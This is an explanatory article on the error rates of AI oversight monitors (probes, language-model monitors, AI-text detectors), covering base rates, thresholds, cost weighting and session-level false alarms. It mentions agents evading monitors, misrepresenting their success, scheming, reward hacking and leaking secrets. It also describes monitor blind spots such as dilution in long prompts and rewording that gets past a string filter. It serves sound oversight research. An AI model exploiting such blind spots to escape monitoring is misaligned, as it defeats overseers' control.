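# Using monitors with unequal false positive and false negative rates in AI oversight

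## What a monitor is and how it errs

In AI oversight, a monitor is a classifier that scores how likely a text, request or action is to be something overseers are looking for. The monitor flags the case when the score passes a set level, called the threshold. Universities use monitors to find essay passages that a language model wrote. AI companies use them to find attempts at misuse in users' requests, and to find deception, sabotage or recklessness in the work of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software).

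Many monitors make one kind of error, false positives or false negatives, far more often than the other. Suppose a monitor flags one agent's session and does not flag the next. The overseer must decide whether to stop the first agent or only look more closely, and whether it is safe to leave the second session unread. For both decisions, the overseer needs the monitor's two error rates and a rough idea of how common the misconduct is, which a single figure such as "95% accurate" does not provide.

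### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

Take 1,000 coding sessions, 20 of which contain serious misconduct. The share of harmful cases, here 2%, is the base rate. The figure is realistic: in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, severe cases of agents evading monitors and of agents misrepresenting their success each turned up in around 2%. An imaginary monitor examines the 1,000 sessions with these results:

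| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (49 of 980, or 5%). The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag (4 of 20, or 20%). Recall is one minus the miss rate, so it is 80% here. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). The same definitions apply to an AI-text detector, with "AI-written" in place of "harmful" and "human-written" in place of "harmless".

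A false positive rate of 5% is easy to misread as "5% of flags are wrong". In the table three flags in four are wrong, because 980 harmless sessions offer many more chances for a false alarm than 20 harmful ones offer for a catch. The lack of a flag is informative too. Only 4 of the 935 unflagged sessions are harmful, about 0.4%, down from 2% before the monitor ran. (Statisticians measure the strength of either result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that result is for a harmful case and for a harmless one.)

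Precision changes with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same. If half of the 1,000 sessions were harmful, the same two error rates would give a precision of 94%. Test sets often contain that much misconduct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on agent runs of which 87% had failed. At the paper's stricter setting, with a recall of 58% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision would be about 38% if one run in twenty failed and about 10% if one in a hundred did.

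The overseer must also define what counts as one case. A monitor may score every step of a task, while the person who responds to alarms deals with whole tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if errors are independent, a false positive rate of 5% per step gives a harmless ten-step task a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For a twenty-step task, the chance is 64%.

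### Moving the threshold

Error rates depend on both the monitor and its threshold. With a higher threshold, the monitor flags only higher scores, so false positives fall and misses rise or stay the same.

The possible thresholds can be shown as a curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. When the threshold is above every score, the monitor flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so the curve moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. A good monitor's curve rises steeply along the left edge before it levels off. If the scores are random, the curve is the diagonal line between the two corners.

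Engineers call this the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and they often summarise it by the area underneath, the AUROC. That area equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, and it averages over long stretches of the curve that no overseer would use. Suppose that 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 95% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 5% catches no harmful cases. Gao found something close to this in practice when a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

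Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, is also misleading when harmful cases are rare. The monitor in the table is right 947 times in 1,000, but a monitor that never flags anything would be right 980 times while missing every harmful case. Recall at a stated false positive rate, often 1%, is more useful in these settings. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports recall this way because each false positive there is a genuine respondent wrongly rejected.

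### Three families of monitor

**AI-text detectors** use only the finished text. Some measure how predictable the words are. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity (how surprising the word choices are) and burstiness (how much that surprise varies through the text), while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. According to *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), statistical signals fade as developers train models to write more like people, and trained classifiers do worse on subjects and language models absent from their training data. Users pay the vendor a fee, which *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) converts into a cost per correctly flagged passage. On that measure, the paper found Pangram about half as expensive as Originality.ai and little more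 than a third as expensive as GPTZero.

It is hard to define a positive case for these detectors, because a student may write a draft and ask a language model to polish it, which leaves human ideas in a model's wording. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, found that the two best of their five detectors caught over 90% of text that a model had written outright, but less than a third of human text that a model had rewritten. The rewritten texts that went unflagged are misses if the rule forbids AI wording, but correct negatives if it forbids only AI authorship.

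**Probes** are small classifiers that take as input the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by learned weights and averages the results over all tokens to get one score. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own small calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which most outsiders don't have. A positive case is whatever the people who labelled the training data marked as positive. In that paper, it was a prompt seeking help with a cyberattack, which can look very much like a prompt from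 someone defending against one.

**Trusted-model monitors** are language models that review another model's work. *Untrusted monitoring* calls a monitor trusted when overseers have a specific reason to believe it will report honestly, for instance because it is too weak to plausibly scheme. An untrusted monitor, usually another instance of the model it watches, can follow more convoluted behaviour but might collude with that model. How to tell which models deserve trust is an open research problem, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists tests for this among the work it wants done.

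These monitors usually read a transcript, and the designer chooses how much of it to show them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also rely on externally visible inputs and outputs.

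Running a second language model over everything is an expensive way to monitor, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that it can double the cost if the monitor is about as capable as the watched model. Short verdicts and selective use reduce this cost considerably, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an overhead of a small number of extra tokens per command. Written instructions define what counts as a positive case, so the definition is easy to change but open to interpretation. In auto mode, it covers actions the user never authorised, even if the agent meant them to be helpful. Under those instructions, a user who asks "can we fix this?" is only asking a question and has not authorised the agent to make the fix.

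### Why the two error rates differ

The imbalance between a monitor's two error rates is often deliberate. Jabarian and Imas recommend a higher threshold where false accusations do more harm than misses, and a lower one where misses do more harm. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and ordinary users are many. Anthropic instead instructed the first stage of auto mode to err on the side of blocking, because a slower second stage rechecks whatever it flags. Training can also create an imbalance. Pangram's developers repeatedly retrain their monitor on difficult human-written examples, which they say pushes false positives towards zero.

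When harmful examples are rare, a monitor can have unequal error rates without anybody choosing them. A classifier that learns from 20 harmful examples and 980 harmless ones can keep its total errors low by giving nearly everything a low score. At the usual cut-off of one half, it seldom flags anything, so it has few false positives and many misses. In spam-detection tests, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that one type of probe ranked messages less well after unbalanced training but often reached high recall after balanced training. Real incidents are also scarce for testing. The evaluation organisation METR released *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, because public labelled records of misconduct in realistic agent work were lacking.

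Some kinds of misconduct are missing from the training data. *Building black box scheming monitors* knew of no public data on the egregious scheming it was most concerned about, so it trained monitors partly on milder behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success while doing the task badly. Such data can't show how well a monitor would recognise egregious scheming. The risk is mainly a higher miss rate, because a harmful act unlike any of the harmful training examples tends to get a low score.

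The cases a monitor meets in use may differ from those in its tests. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks buried in prompts approaching a million tokens. A linear probe missed 99% of these attacks, and a probe that gives some tokens more weight than others missed 88%, while both flagged at most 0.5% of harmless long prompts. Averaging largely explains this imbalance, since a few harmful lines barely change the average over a very long prompt. Language-model monitors also miss more when the input is long. In *Classifier context rot*, the frontier models Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

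A shift can raise false positives instead. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one of their detectors had learned, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. With AI-text detectors, even the direction of the change is hard to predict. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing and found that the same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others.

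### What a new threshold can repair

Moving the threshold corrects only some of this imbalance. It helps when harmful cases still score higher than harmless ones, but all the scores have shifted up or down together.

Abbasi and colleagues set a detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. On banking tasks, which that data had left out, the detector caught only 35% of attacks, though its AUROC was still 0.92. It still ranked attacks high, but many scored below the threshold, so lowering the threshold would recover much of the loss. On runs from a different benchmark, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. Lowering the threshold there would raise the false positive rate as fast as the share of attacks caught.

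Even a repairable monitor needs labelled cases from the new setting, which the overseer usually lacks. Abbasi and colleagues tried resetting thresholds with 200 unlabelled runs. For one detector, this lowered the false positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still far too high for most uses. When the ranking itself has failed, the monitor has to change. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average over the whole prompt with the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. This cut the miss rate on long attacks to 3%, with a false positive rate of 1.2% on long harmless prompts.

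A single pair of error rates does not show whether a different threshold would work better. Epoch AI found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages and missed 10% to 11% of AI passages written in imitation of a particular author. A slightly lower threshold might catch the missed passages with few false positives, or those passages might score exactly like human prose. Epoch AI used each product's default verdict, so its figures fit either explanation. Trying many thresholds on the same scored texts, as Jabarian and Imas did in their own tests, would show which is correct.

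### What happens after a flag

A flag is a report that a score has passed the threshold, and the response to it is a separate decision. The mildest response is to log the case so that someone can count or study such cases later. The system can also attach a warning. For example, when a probe in auto mode detects what looks like a planted instruction in a web page, the system adds a note telling the agent to treat the page with suspicion. The flag can also trigger a second check by a better monitor that uses more compute. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, in which a monitor that uses less compute screens everything and passes some cases on.

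Human review takes time, and much of it may be spent on harmless cases. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, when 5% of respondents used AI, only about 29% of the ten respondents who looked most suspicious had actually used it.

Blocking is quick and needs no person, but every false positive interrupts legitimate work. How disruptive this is depends on what happens after the block. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach, so a false positive typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

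An accusation is the hardest response to take back. A false positive directly harms the student charged with cheating or the survey respondent refused payment, and they cannot simply try again. *Style as a Confound* advises against treating a detector's output as definitive evidence of AI use, especially in academic settings, where editing is common.

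## Theory: what a flag proves and where to set the threshold

Making an accusation requires stronger evidence than writing a note in a log. How much stronger depends on the monitor's false positive and false negative rates, the base rate, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Two monitors with opposite errors

Two hypothetical monitors examine a coding agent's actions one at a time. Monitor A has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 20%. Monitor B has a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 0.5%.

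The likelihood ratio of a flag measures how strongly the flag indicates that an action is harmful. It is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags divided by the share of harmless actions that it flags. For A, this is 80% divided by 0.5%, or 160. For B, it is 99.5% divided by 20%, or about 5. When a monitor examines an action and does not flag it, the ratio uses the shares left unflagged instead. A leaves 20% of harmful actions and 99.5% of harmless ones unflagged, a ratio of about 1/5. B leaves 0.5% and 80% unflagged, a ratio of 1/160.

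These ratios multiply the odds of harm, which are the number of harmful actions for each harmless one. Suppose a batch contains H harmful and N harmless actions, so the odds are H/N before any monitoring. A flags 0.8 × H of the harmful actions and 0.005 × N of the harmless ones. Among the flagged actions, the odds are therefore 160 × H/N. The same reasoning gives a general rule, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds:

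odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

| | Effect of a flag on the odds of harm | Effect of silence on the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | multiplies by 160 | divides by about 5 |
| Monitor B | multiplies by about 5 | divides by 160 |

Monitor A is better for confirming a suspicion, and monitor B is better for ruling one out. If an overseer thinks an action is as likely to be harmful as not, a flag from A raises the probability of harm from 50% to 99.4%, but no flag lowers it only to 17%. With B, a flag raises it only to 83%, but no flag lowers it to 0.6%. An overseer can also run both monitors, though the benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

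Doctors have long used tests in these two ways and have a mnemonic for each. SPIN, which describes A, means that a positive result on a specific test (one with few false positives) rules a disease in. SNOUT, which describes B, means that a negative result on a sensitive test (one with few misses) rules it out.

In *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* (2019), Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues argue that doctors should drop both mnemonics, because each uses only one error rate and ignores how common the disease is. If 40% of patients have a condition, a positive result on a test with 80% specificity is right 73% of the time if the test's sensitivity is also 80%, but only 57% of the time if it is 40%. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* makes the same point about screening tests, many of which do well on one rate and badly on the other. In the extreme case,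 a monitor with 0.5% false positives and 99.5% misses flags 0.5% of harmless actions and 0.5% of harmful ones, so its flags are no evidence of harm.

By a common medical convention, a likelihood ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a condition, and one below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. A's flag easily meets the first threshold and B's silence easily meets the second, while B's flag and A's silence count as weak evidence. However, these labels are based on shifts in probability that apply when between 10% and 90% of patients have the condition, and serious misconduct by AI agents is usually much rarer.

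### What the base rate does to a flag

Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are harmful. Monitor A catches 80 of the 100 and also flags about 5,000 harmless actions, so its precision is about 1.6%. A flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by about 160, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. If 1% of the actions were harmful, A's precision would be about 62% with the same error rates.

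| Base rate | Harmful share of A's flags | Harmful share of B's flags | Harmful among actions A leaves unflagged | Harmful among actions B leaves unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 4.8% | 1 in 490 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 99.4% | 83% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 160 |

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the same problem for lie detectors. It considers a test whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, close to that of B's flag. If half of the criminal suspects tested are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If a security agency screens staff of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail are lying. The Council also considers a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it expects any polygraph to be. If the agency set that test's threshold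 to catch 16 of 20 serious violators among 10,000 employees, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Across the cases the Council calculated, the base rate affected the number of false alarms per catch far more than the threshold or the quality of the test did.

Computer security has even lower base rates. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would only reduce that share to 58%, so false positives matter far more than misses in this example. Axelsson doubts that operators would keep responding even if half the alarms were real, because studies of power stations and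 factories suggest that people lose faith in an alarm well before half its alerts are false.

Current monitors for AI agents have precision in roughly that range, even on research datasets. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were on safe runs in four combinations of dataset and monitor.

When harmful actions are rare, an unflagged action is very likely to be harmless even if the monitor is useless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, 99.99% of all actions are harmless before any monitor runs, compared with 99.998% of the actions that A does not flag. An overseer who samples unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little about A, since a monitor that never flags anything would almost certainly pass the same check. The 20 harmful actions that A misses in each million may still matter a great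 deal if each could do serious damage.

Some monitors report a probability of harm, which assumes a base rate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting such a probability from one base rate to another. In terms of odds, the formula divides by the old base-rate odds and multiplies by the new ones. Suppose a monitor trained on a dataset that was half harmful gives an action a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. Where only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. The formula assumes that harmful actions look the same in both settings, and that harmless ones do too.

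With precision this low, whether an overseer should act on a flag or ignore it depends on the costs of the action and of the harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring every flag would make the detector useless, while acting on every flag would be costly.

### When a flag justifies an action

An overseer deciding whether to take an action, such as blocking a command, can make two kinds of error. Blocking a harmless command (a false alarm) causes a loss F, and allowing a harmful one (a miss) causes a loss M. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F from blocking and p × M from allowing. Blocking is better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M.

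The odds of harm after a monitor's result are the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. Substituting this gives a rule for the evidence itself:

act when likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (harmless cases per harmful case)

We call the right-hand side the bar. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and one action in 10,000 is harmful, the bar is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. A's flag, at 160, exceeds the bar and so justifies blocking the command, but B's flag, at 5, does not.

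At this base rate, over 98% of the commands that A flags are harmless, but blocking all the flagged commands is still right. Elkan makes the same point about a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. A precision of 1.6% can be enough to justify an action that does little damage when it is wrong, though it would be far too low to justify an accusation.

The total losses confirm the rule. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a missed harmful action counts as 1,000, then with no monitor, the 100 harmful actions in a million produce a loss of 100,000 units. If the overseer blocks whatever A flags, the loss is 25,000 units, with 5,000 from false alarms and 20,000 from the 20 misses. If the overseer blocks whatever B flags, the false alarms alone produce a loss of about 200,000 units, twice the loss with no monitor.

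Now suppose the overseer can use a response, such as pausing the command for a quick automatic check, that prevents the same harm but causes a tenth of the loss when it is wrong. The bar drops to about 1, so B's flag is now sufficient. Acting on A's flags and acting on B's flags would each result in a total loss of about 20,500 units. If the loss from a wrong response falls by another factor of ten, the bar drops to 0.1. The ratio when A doesn't flag an action is 0.2, which is above that bar, so the overseer should respond to every action whether A flags it or not. The overseer can still use B to exempt about 800,000 harmless actions in each million.

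The right threshold therefore depends on the action a flag triggers as much as on the monitor. One monitor can reasonably have several thresholds, with a low one for extra checks and a high one for blocking. An appeals process also justifies a lower threshold, because it makes false alarms less harmful to the people affected. In tests of *CURA* (2026), an alarm system for agents that operate a computer, stopping every flagged run reduced the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing flagged runs off instead avoided that loss.

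Gmail is an older example of an operator choosing error rates to suit the action. Bursztein (2018) reports in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* that Google accepted a miss rate of 0.1% in Gmail's spam filter to get false positives down to 0.05%, because users hate to lose an important message but don't mind deleting occasional spam. Bursztein recommends the opposite imbalance for account recovery, where someone locked out of an account tries to prove that it is theirs. The system should refuse doubtful claims, even though this locks out some real owners, because letting in a hacker is much worse.

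Gmail's 0.1% may not be a true miss rate. *The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (Somanchi, 2015), an earlier Gmail announcement, gives nearly the same pair of figures, but its 0.1% is an upper limit on the share of the average inbox that is spam. That share depends on how much spam arrives. If a tenth of incoming mail were spam, a filter that left the inbox with 0.1% spam would have missed about 0.9% of the spam.

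### Putting numbers on the costs

The rule uses only the ratio of F to M, but that ratio is easy to miscalculate. Elkan shows that a full table of losses, with one entry for each combination of decision and truth, reduces to a single ratio for making decisions. F is how much more is lost by acting on a harmless case than by not acting, and M is how much more is lost by not acting on a harmful case than by acting. For example, if blocking a command prevents only half the damage, M is half the damage.

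All entries in a cost table must also use the same baseline. Elkan found this mistake in a well-known German bank loan dataset. Its table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refused applicant neither borrows nor repays, so the bank's cash position is the same either way. The table includes a lost profit in one entry and omits it from another. An overseer could make the same mistake by counting delayed work as a loss from a false alarm while also counting the completed work as a benefit of leaving the agent alone.

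The ratio can differ between actions. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so large payments justify more caution. Similarly, deleting a production database can do far more damage than deleting a temporary file, so a single threshold would be too lax for the database or too strict for the file.

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a flag from A justifies blocking when a miss is more than about 63 times as bad as a false alarm, while a flag from B justifies it only when a miss is more than about 2,000 times as bad. An overseer who puts the ratio anywhere between 100 and 1,500 would therefore block on A's flags but not on B's. A more precise estimate would matter only if the ratio were close to 63 or 2,000.

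A flag doesn't show how high the score was, and this can matter more than small errors in estimating the losses from wrong decisions. A's likelihood ratio of 160 is an average over everything it flags. Suppose that A gives very high scores to 70% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, and scores just above the threshold to another 10% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 700 for the very high scores and only 25 for the others. For an action with a bar of 50, the overseer should act only on the very high scores, even though the average is above the bar.

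### The best use of a limited number of false alarms

Many overseers have a fixed limit on how many flags they can review or how many false positives they can accept. For example, a team of reviewers can read only so many flags a day, or a university decides that its detector may wrongly flag at most one honest student in 1,000. These overseers need the rule that catches the most misconduct within their limit.

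Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, answered this question for statistical tests in general. Applied to monitoring, their lemma implies that, among all rules with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest recall flags the cases whose likelihood ratio is above some constant. A lower permitted false positive rate requires a higher constant.

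The proof compares the likelihood ratio rule with any other rule that has the same false positive rate. A transcript's likelihood ratio is how often it occurs among harmful cases divided by how often it occurs among harmless ones, so it measures how much recall flagging that transcript adds per unit of false positive rate. The other rule must flag some transcripts below the constant in place of some above it. Each transcript it adds contributes less recall per unit of false positive rate than each one it leaves out, so its total recall is lower, or at best equal.

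The lemma can help reviewers choose which flags to read when they can't read them all. Monitor A flags about 5,080 of the million actions, but suppose that reviewers can read only 1,100. If they read the flagged actions with very high scores, they see about 1,070, of which 70 are harmful. If they picked 1,070 of A's flags at random, they would expect to find about 17 harmful actions.

The cost rule also flags everything above a certain likelihood ratio. The base rate and the costs determine how far down the ranking the overseer should go, but not the order. Neyman and Pearson observed that, where a single best ranking exists, even knowing the exact prior probability of each alternative would not improve the test. They discussed prior probabilities in more detail in a follow-up, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*.

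Real monitors' scores only approximate the likelihood ratio, so a better monitor may catch more misconduct at the same false positive rate. There may also be no single best ranking, because misconduct comes in many forms. Neyman and Pearson show that the best rule for detecting one alternative can differ from the best rule for another. An agent that sabotages code leaves different traces from one that lies about its test results. With a fixed number of false alarms, catching more sabotage may mean catching fewer lies, so the overseer must decide how much each matters.

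The guarantee applies to a series of decisions. Neyman and Pearson describe a test as a rule of behaviour that ensures its users will "not be too often wrong" in the long run, and they state that it cannot show whether a particular hypothesis is true. Similarly, a university may promise that its detector flags only one honest student in 1,000, but that rate doesn't show whether a particular flagged student cheated.

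### Fixed limits or explicit costs?

The main argument for a fixed limit is that the harm from some errors is very hard to quantify. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives the example of medical tests, whose errors cause anxiety and pain as well as expense. Doctors usually require a minimum accuracy for one group, such as patients with the disease, and then maximize accuracy for the other. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, add that it can be immoral to put a number on such harm at all. A limit on false positives is also practical because an overseer can check it using only harmless cases, which are plentiful.

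Fairness is another reason for a fixed limit. Under the cost rule, the threshold falls as misconduct becomes more common, so an honest student would face a higher risk of a false accusation just because many classmates cheat. A fixed limit gives honest students the same protection in every class, provided the detector treats their writing alike.

The argument for explicit costs is that a limit already implies a cost ratio. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use this connection to solve problems with fixed limits by turning them into problems with costs. An overseer can also use it to calculate the ratio for a given limit. With a limit of 0.5% false positives, A's weaker flags have a likelihood ratio of 25. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, acting on those flags makes sense only if a miss is at least 400 times as bad as a false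 alarm. If one in 100 is harmful, a miss need only be about 4 times as bad. A committee that fixed the limit without considering the base rate may have chosen one whose implied cost ratio none of its members would defend.

The two methods give different answers when the base rate changes. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and that the overseer uses A with its limit of 0.5%. If misconduct falls to one action in a million, the bar rises to about 1,000, and even A's very high scores no longer justify blocking. Under the fixed limit, the overseer would still block about 5,000 harmless actions in each million to stop, at best, one harmful action. If misconduct rises to one action in 100, perhaps during an organised attack, the bar falls to about 0.1. The overseer should then block even the actions that A leaves unflagged, or switch to B, but the fixed limit does not allow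 either change.

They also differ when a monitor is very good. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions with a 0.1% false positive rate, and the limit on that rate is 5%. Maximising recall within the limit means lowering the threshold until the monitor flags another 4.9% of harmless actions. If this catches another 0.5% of harmful ones, the likelihood ratio of the extra flags is about 0.1, so the newly flagged actions are less likely to be harmful than the average action. An overseer who also weighed false positives against missed harmful actions would stop well below the limit.

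Weighting the two types of error explicitly is the better way to set a threshold for automated responses to AI agents, where the stakes vary widely and a false alarm mostly causes delay. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes. For accusations against people, a fixed limit on the false positive rate is easier to justify, because a false accusation harms an individual who gains little when the system catches misconduct elsewhere. The overseer can still calculate the relative weights that the limit implies and reconsider the limit if they are absurd. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to the balance between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one, which they said "must be left to the investigator". The National Research Council would leave it to elected officials or their appointees, at least for the screening of security staff.

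Both methods are only as good as the error rates they use, and those rates are always estimates. Huang shows that a threshold chosen to only just meet a limit when tested on the training data will, on average, violate that limit on new data.

### From single actions to whole sessions

Even with A's low false positive rate, false alarms add up over a long session, as in Gao's calculation for shorter tasks. If errors are independent, A raises at least one false alarm in about 63% of harmless 200-action sessions (1 − 0.995^200). To lower that share to 5%, A would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 3,900 per action.

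This greatly weakens the evidence if the overseer treats any flag as a mark against the whole session. A flags something in about 93% of sessions with one harmful action among 200, compared with 63% of harmless sessions of that length. The likelihood ratio for a session containing a flag is therefore about 1.5, although each flag still has a ratio of 160 for the action it marks. An overseer can reasonably block that action, but has almost no grounds for treating the rest of the session as suspect. A session with no flags still has its odds of harm divided by about 5.

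Errors are seldom independent, because whatever triggers one false alarm is likely to occur again in the same session. An unusual coding style might cause dozens of false alarms in one session and none in the next. If A's false alarms were packed into as few sessions as possible, with every action in those sessions flagged, only 0.5% of harmless sessions would be affected. If they were spread evenly, every harmless session would contain exactly one. The same rate per action can therefore produce any rate per session between 0.5% and 100%, so the overseer has to measure the session rate directly.

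*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how different the two rates can look in an experiment. One AI agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret that its operator had told it to protect, such as a password-like token for releasing software. A probe read the second agent's activations before each reply. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless replies, the probe caught 82% of the replies that leaked the secret. But stopping the agent at the first alarm would have halted most of the harmless episodes.

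One solution is to set the threshold on whole runs. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for detecting agent runs that will fail, takes a set of successful runs and records each run's highest score at any step. To allow false alarms in 5% of runs, it sets the threshold so that only about 5% of these highest scores exceed it, with a small margin for the limited sample size. Clustering no longer matters, because each run counts once however many of its steps score highly. However, the threshold is stricter at each step, which causes more misses.

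The limit holds only for runs like those in the sample. *CURA* applied its monitor to runs by a more advanced model without resetting the threshold, and the false alarm rate tripled. The paper recommends resetting the threshold for each new setting, using successful runs from that setting.

### Monitors that err in only one direction

At the extreme, some monitors with unequal error rates almost eliminate one kind of error. Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, design such a monitor for systems that change state at random and can be observed only through their outputs. The designer needs exact mathematical models of how the system behaves when working and when faulty. If the system is faulty, the monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually. If the system is working, the monitor stays silent forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses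 ε.

Guarantees of this kind are possible because evidence accumulates. After each output, a monitor can calculate how much more probable the whole sequence so far is under the faulty model than under the working one. If the system is working, this likelihood ratio averages 1 at any sequence length, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. With a threshold of 1,000, a working system has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing a false alarm, however long it runs. If the system is faulty and the two models differ enough, the ratio eventually passes any threshold. The average wait for the alarm grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each tenfold cut in false alarms requires roughly the same number of extra observations.

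AI oversight seldom meets these conditions. Nobody has an exact model of how a language model behaves when it is scheming, or of everything it does when it is not. The guarantee of an eventual alarm also does not limit the damage an agent can do before the alarm. An agent that misbehaves once in a short session leaves little evidence to accumulate.

Simple rules can also have one-sided errors. In Raghav's experiment, each secret was a fixed string of characters, so a filter that searched for that string would have caught every leak. Such a filter almost never flags a message that doesn't contain the secret, but an agent can get past it by rewording or translating what it reveals. The filter can also produce false positives, depending on what the operator allows. In two of Raghav's episodes, the agent wrote the secret back into the protected file where it belonged, which the filter would have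 flagged even though it broke no rule.

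## Statistics: how well each error rate can be known

An overseer has to estimate both of a monitor's error rates from samples, and the estimate of the false positive rate is usually much better because harmless cases are plentiful and confirmed harmful ones are scarce. A day of ordinary traffic includes thousands of harmless agent actions, and the estimate hardly changes even if one in 10,000 actions assumed to be harmless is not. For detectors of AI-generated text, the harmless cases are human writing, which is easy to find from before language models became common. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use web pages from before 2022 to help estimate their detectors' false positive rates. To estimate a false negative rate, someone must first find or stage harmful cases.

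### Margins of error

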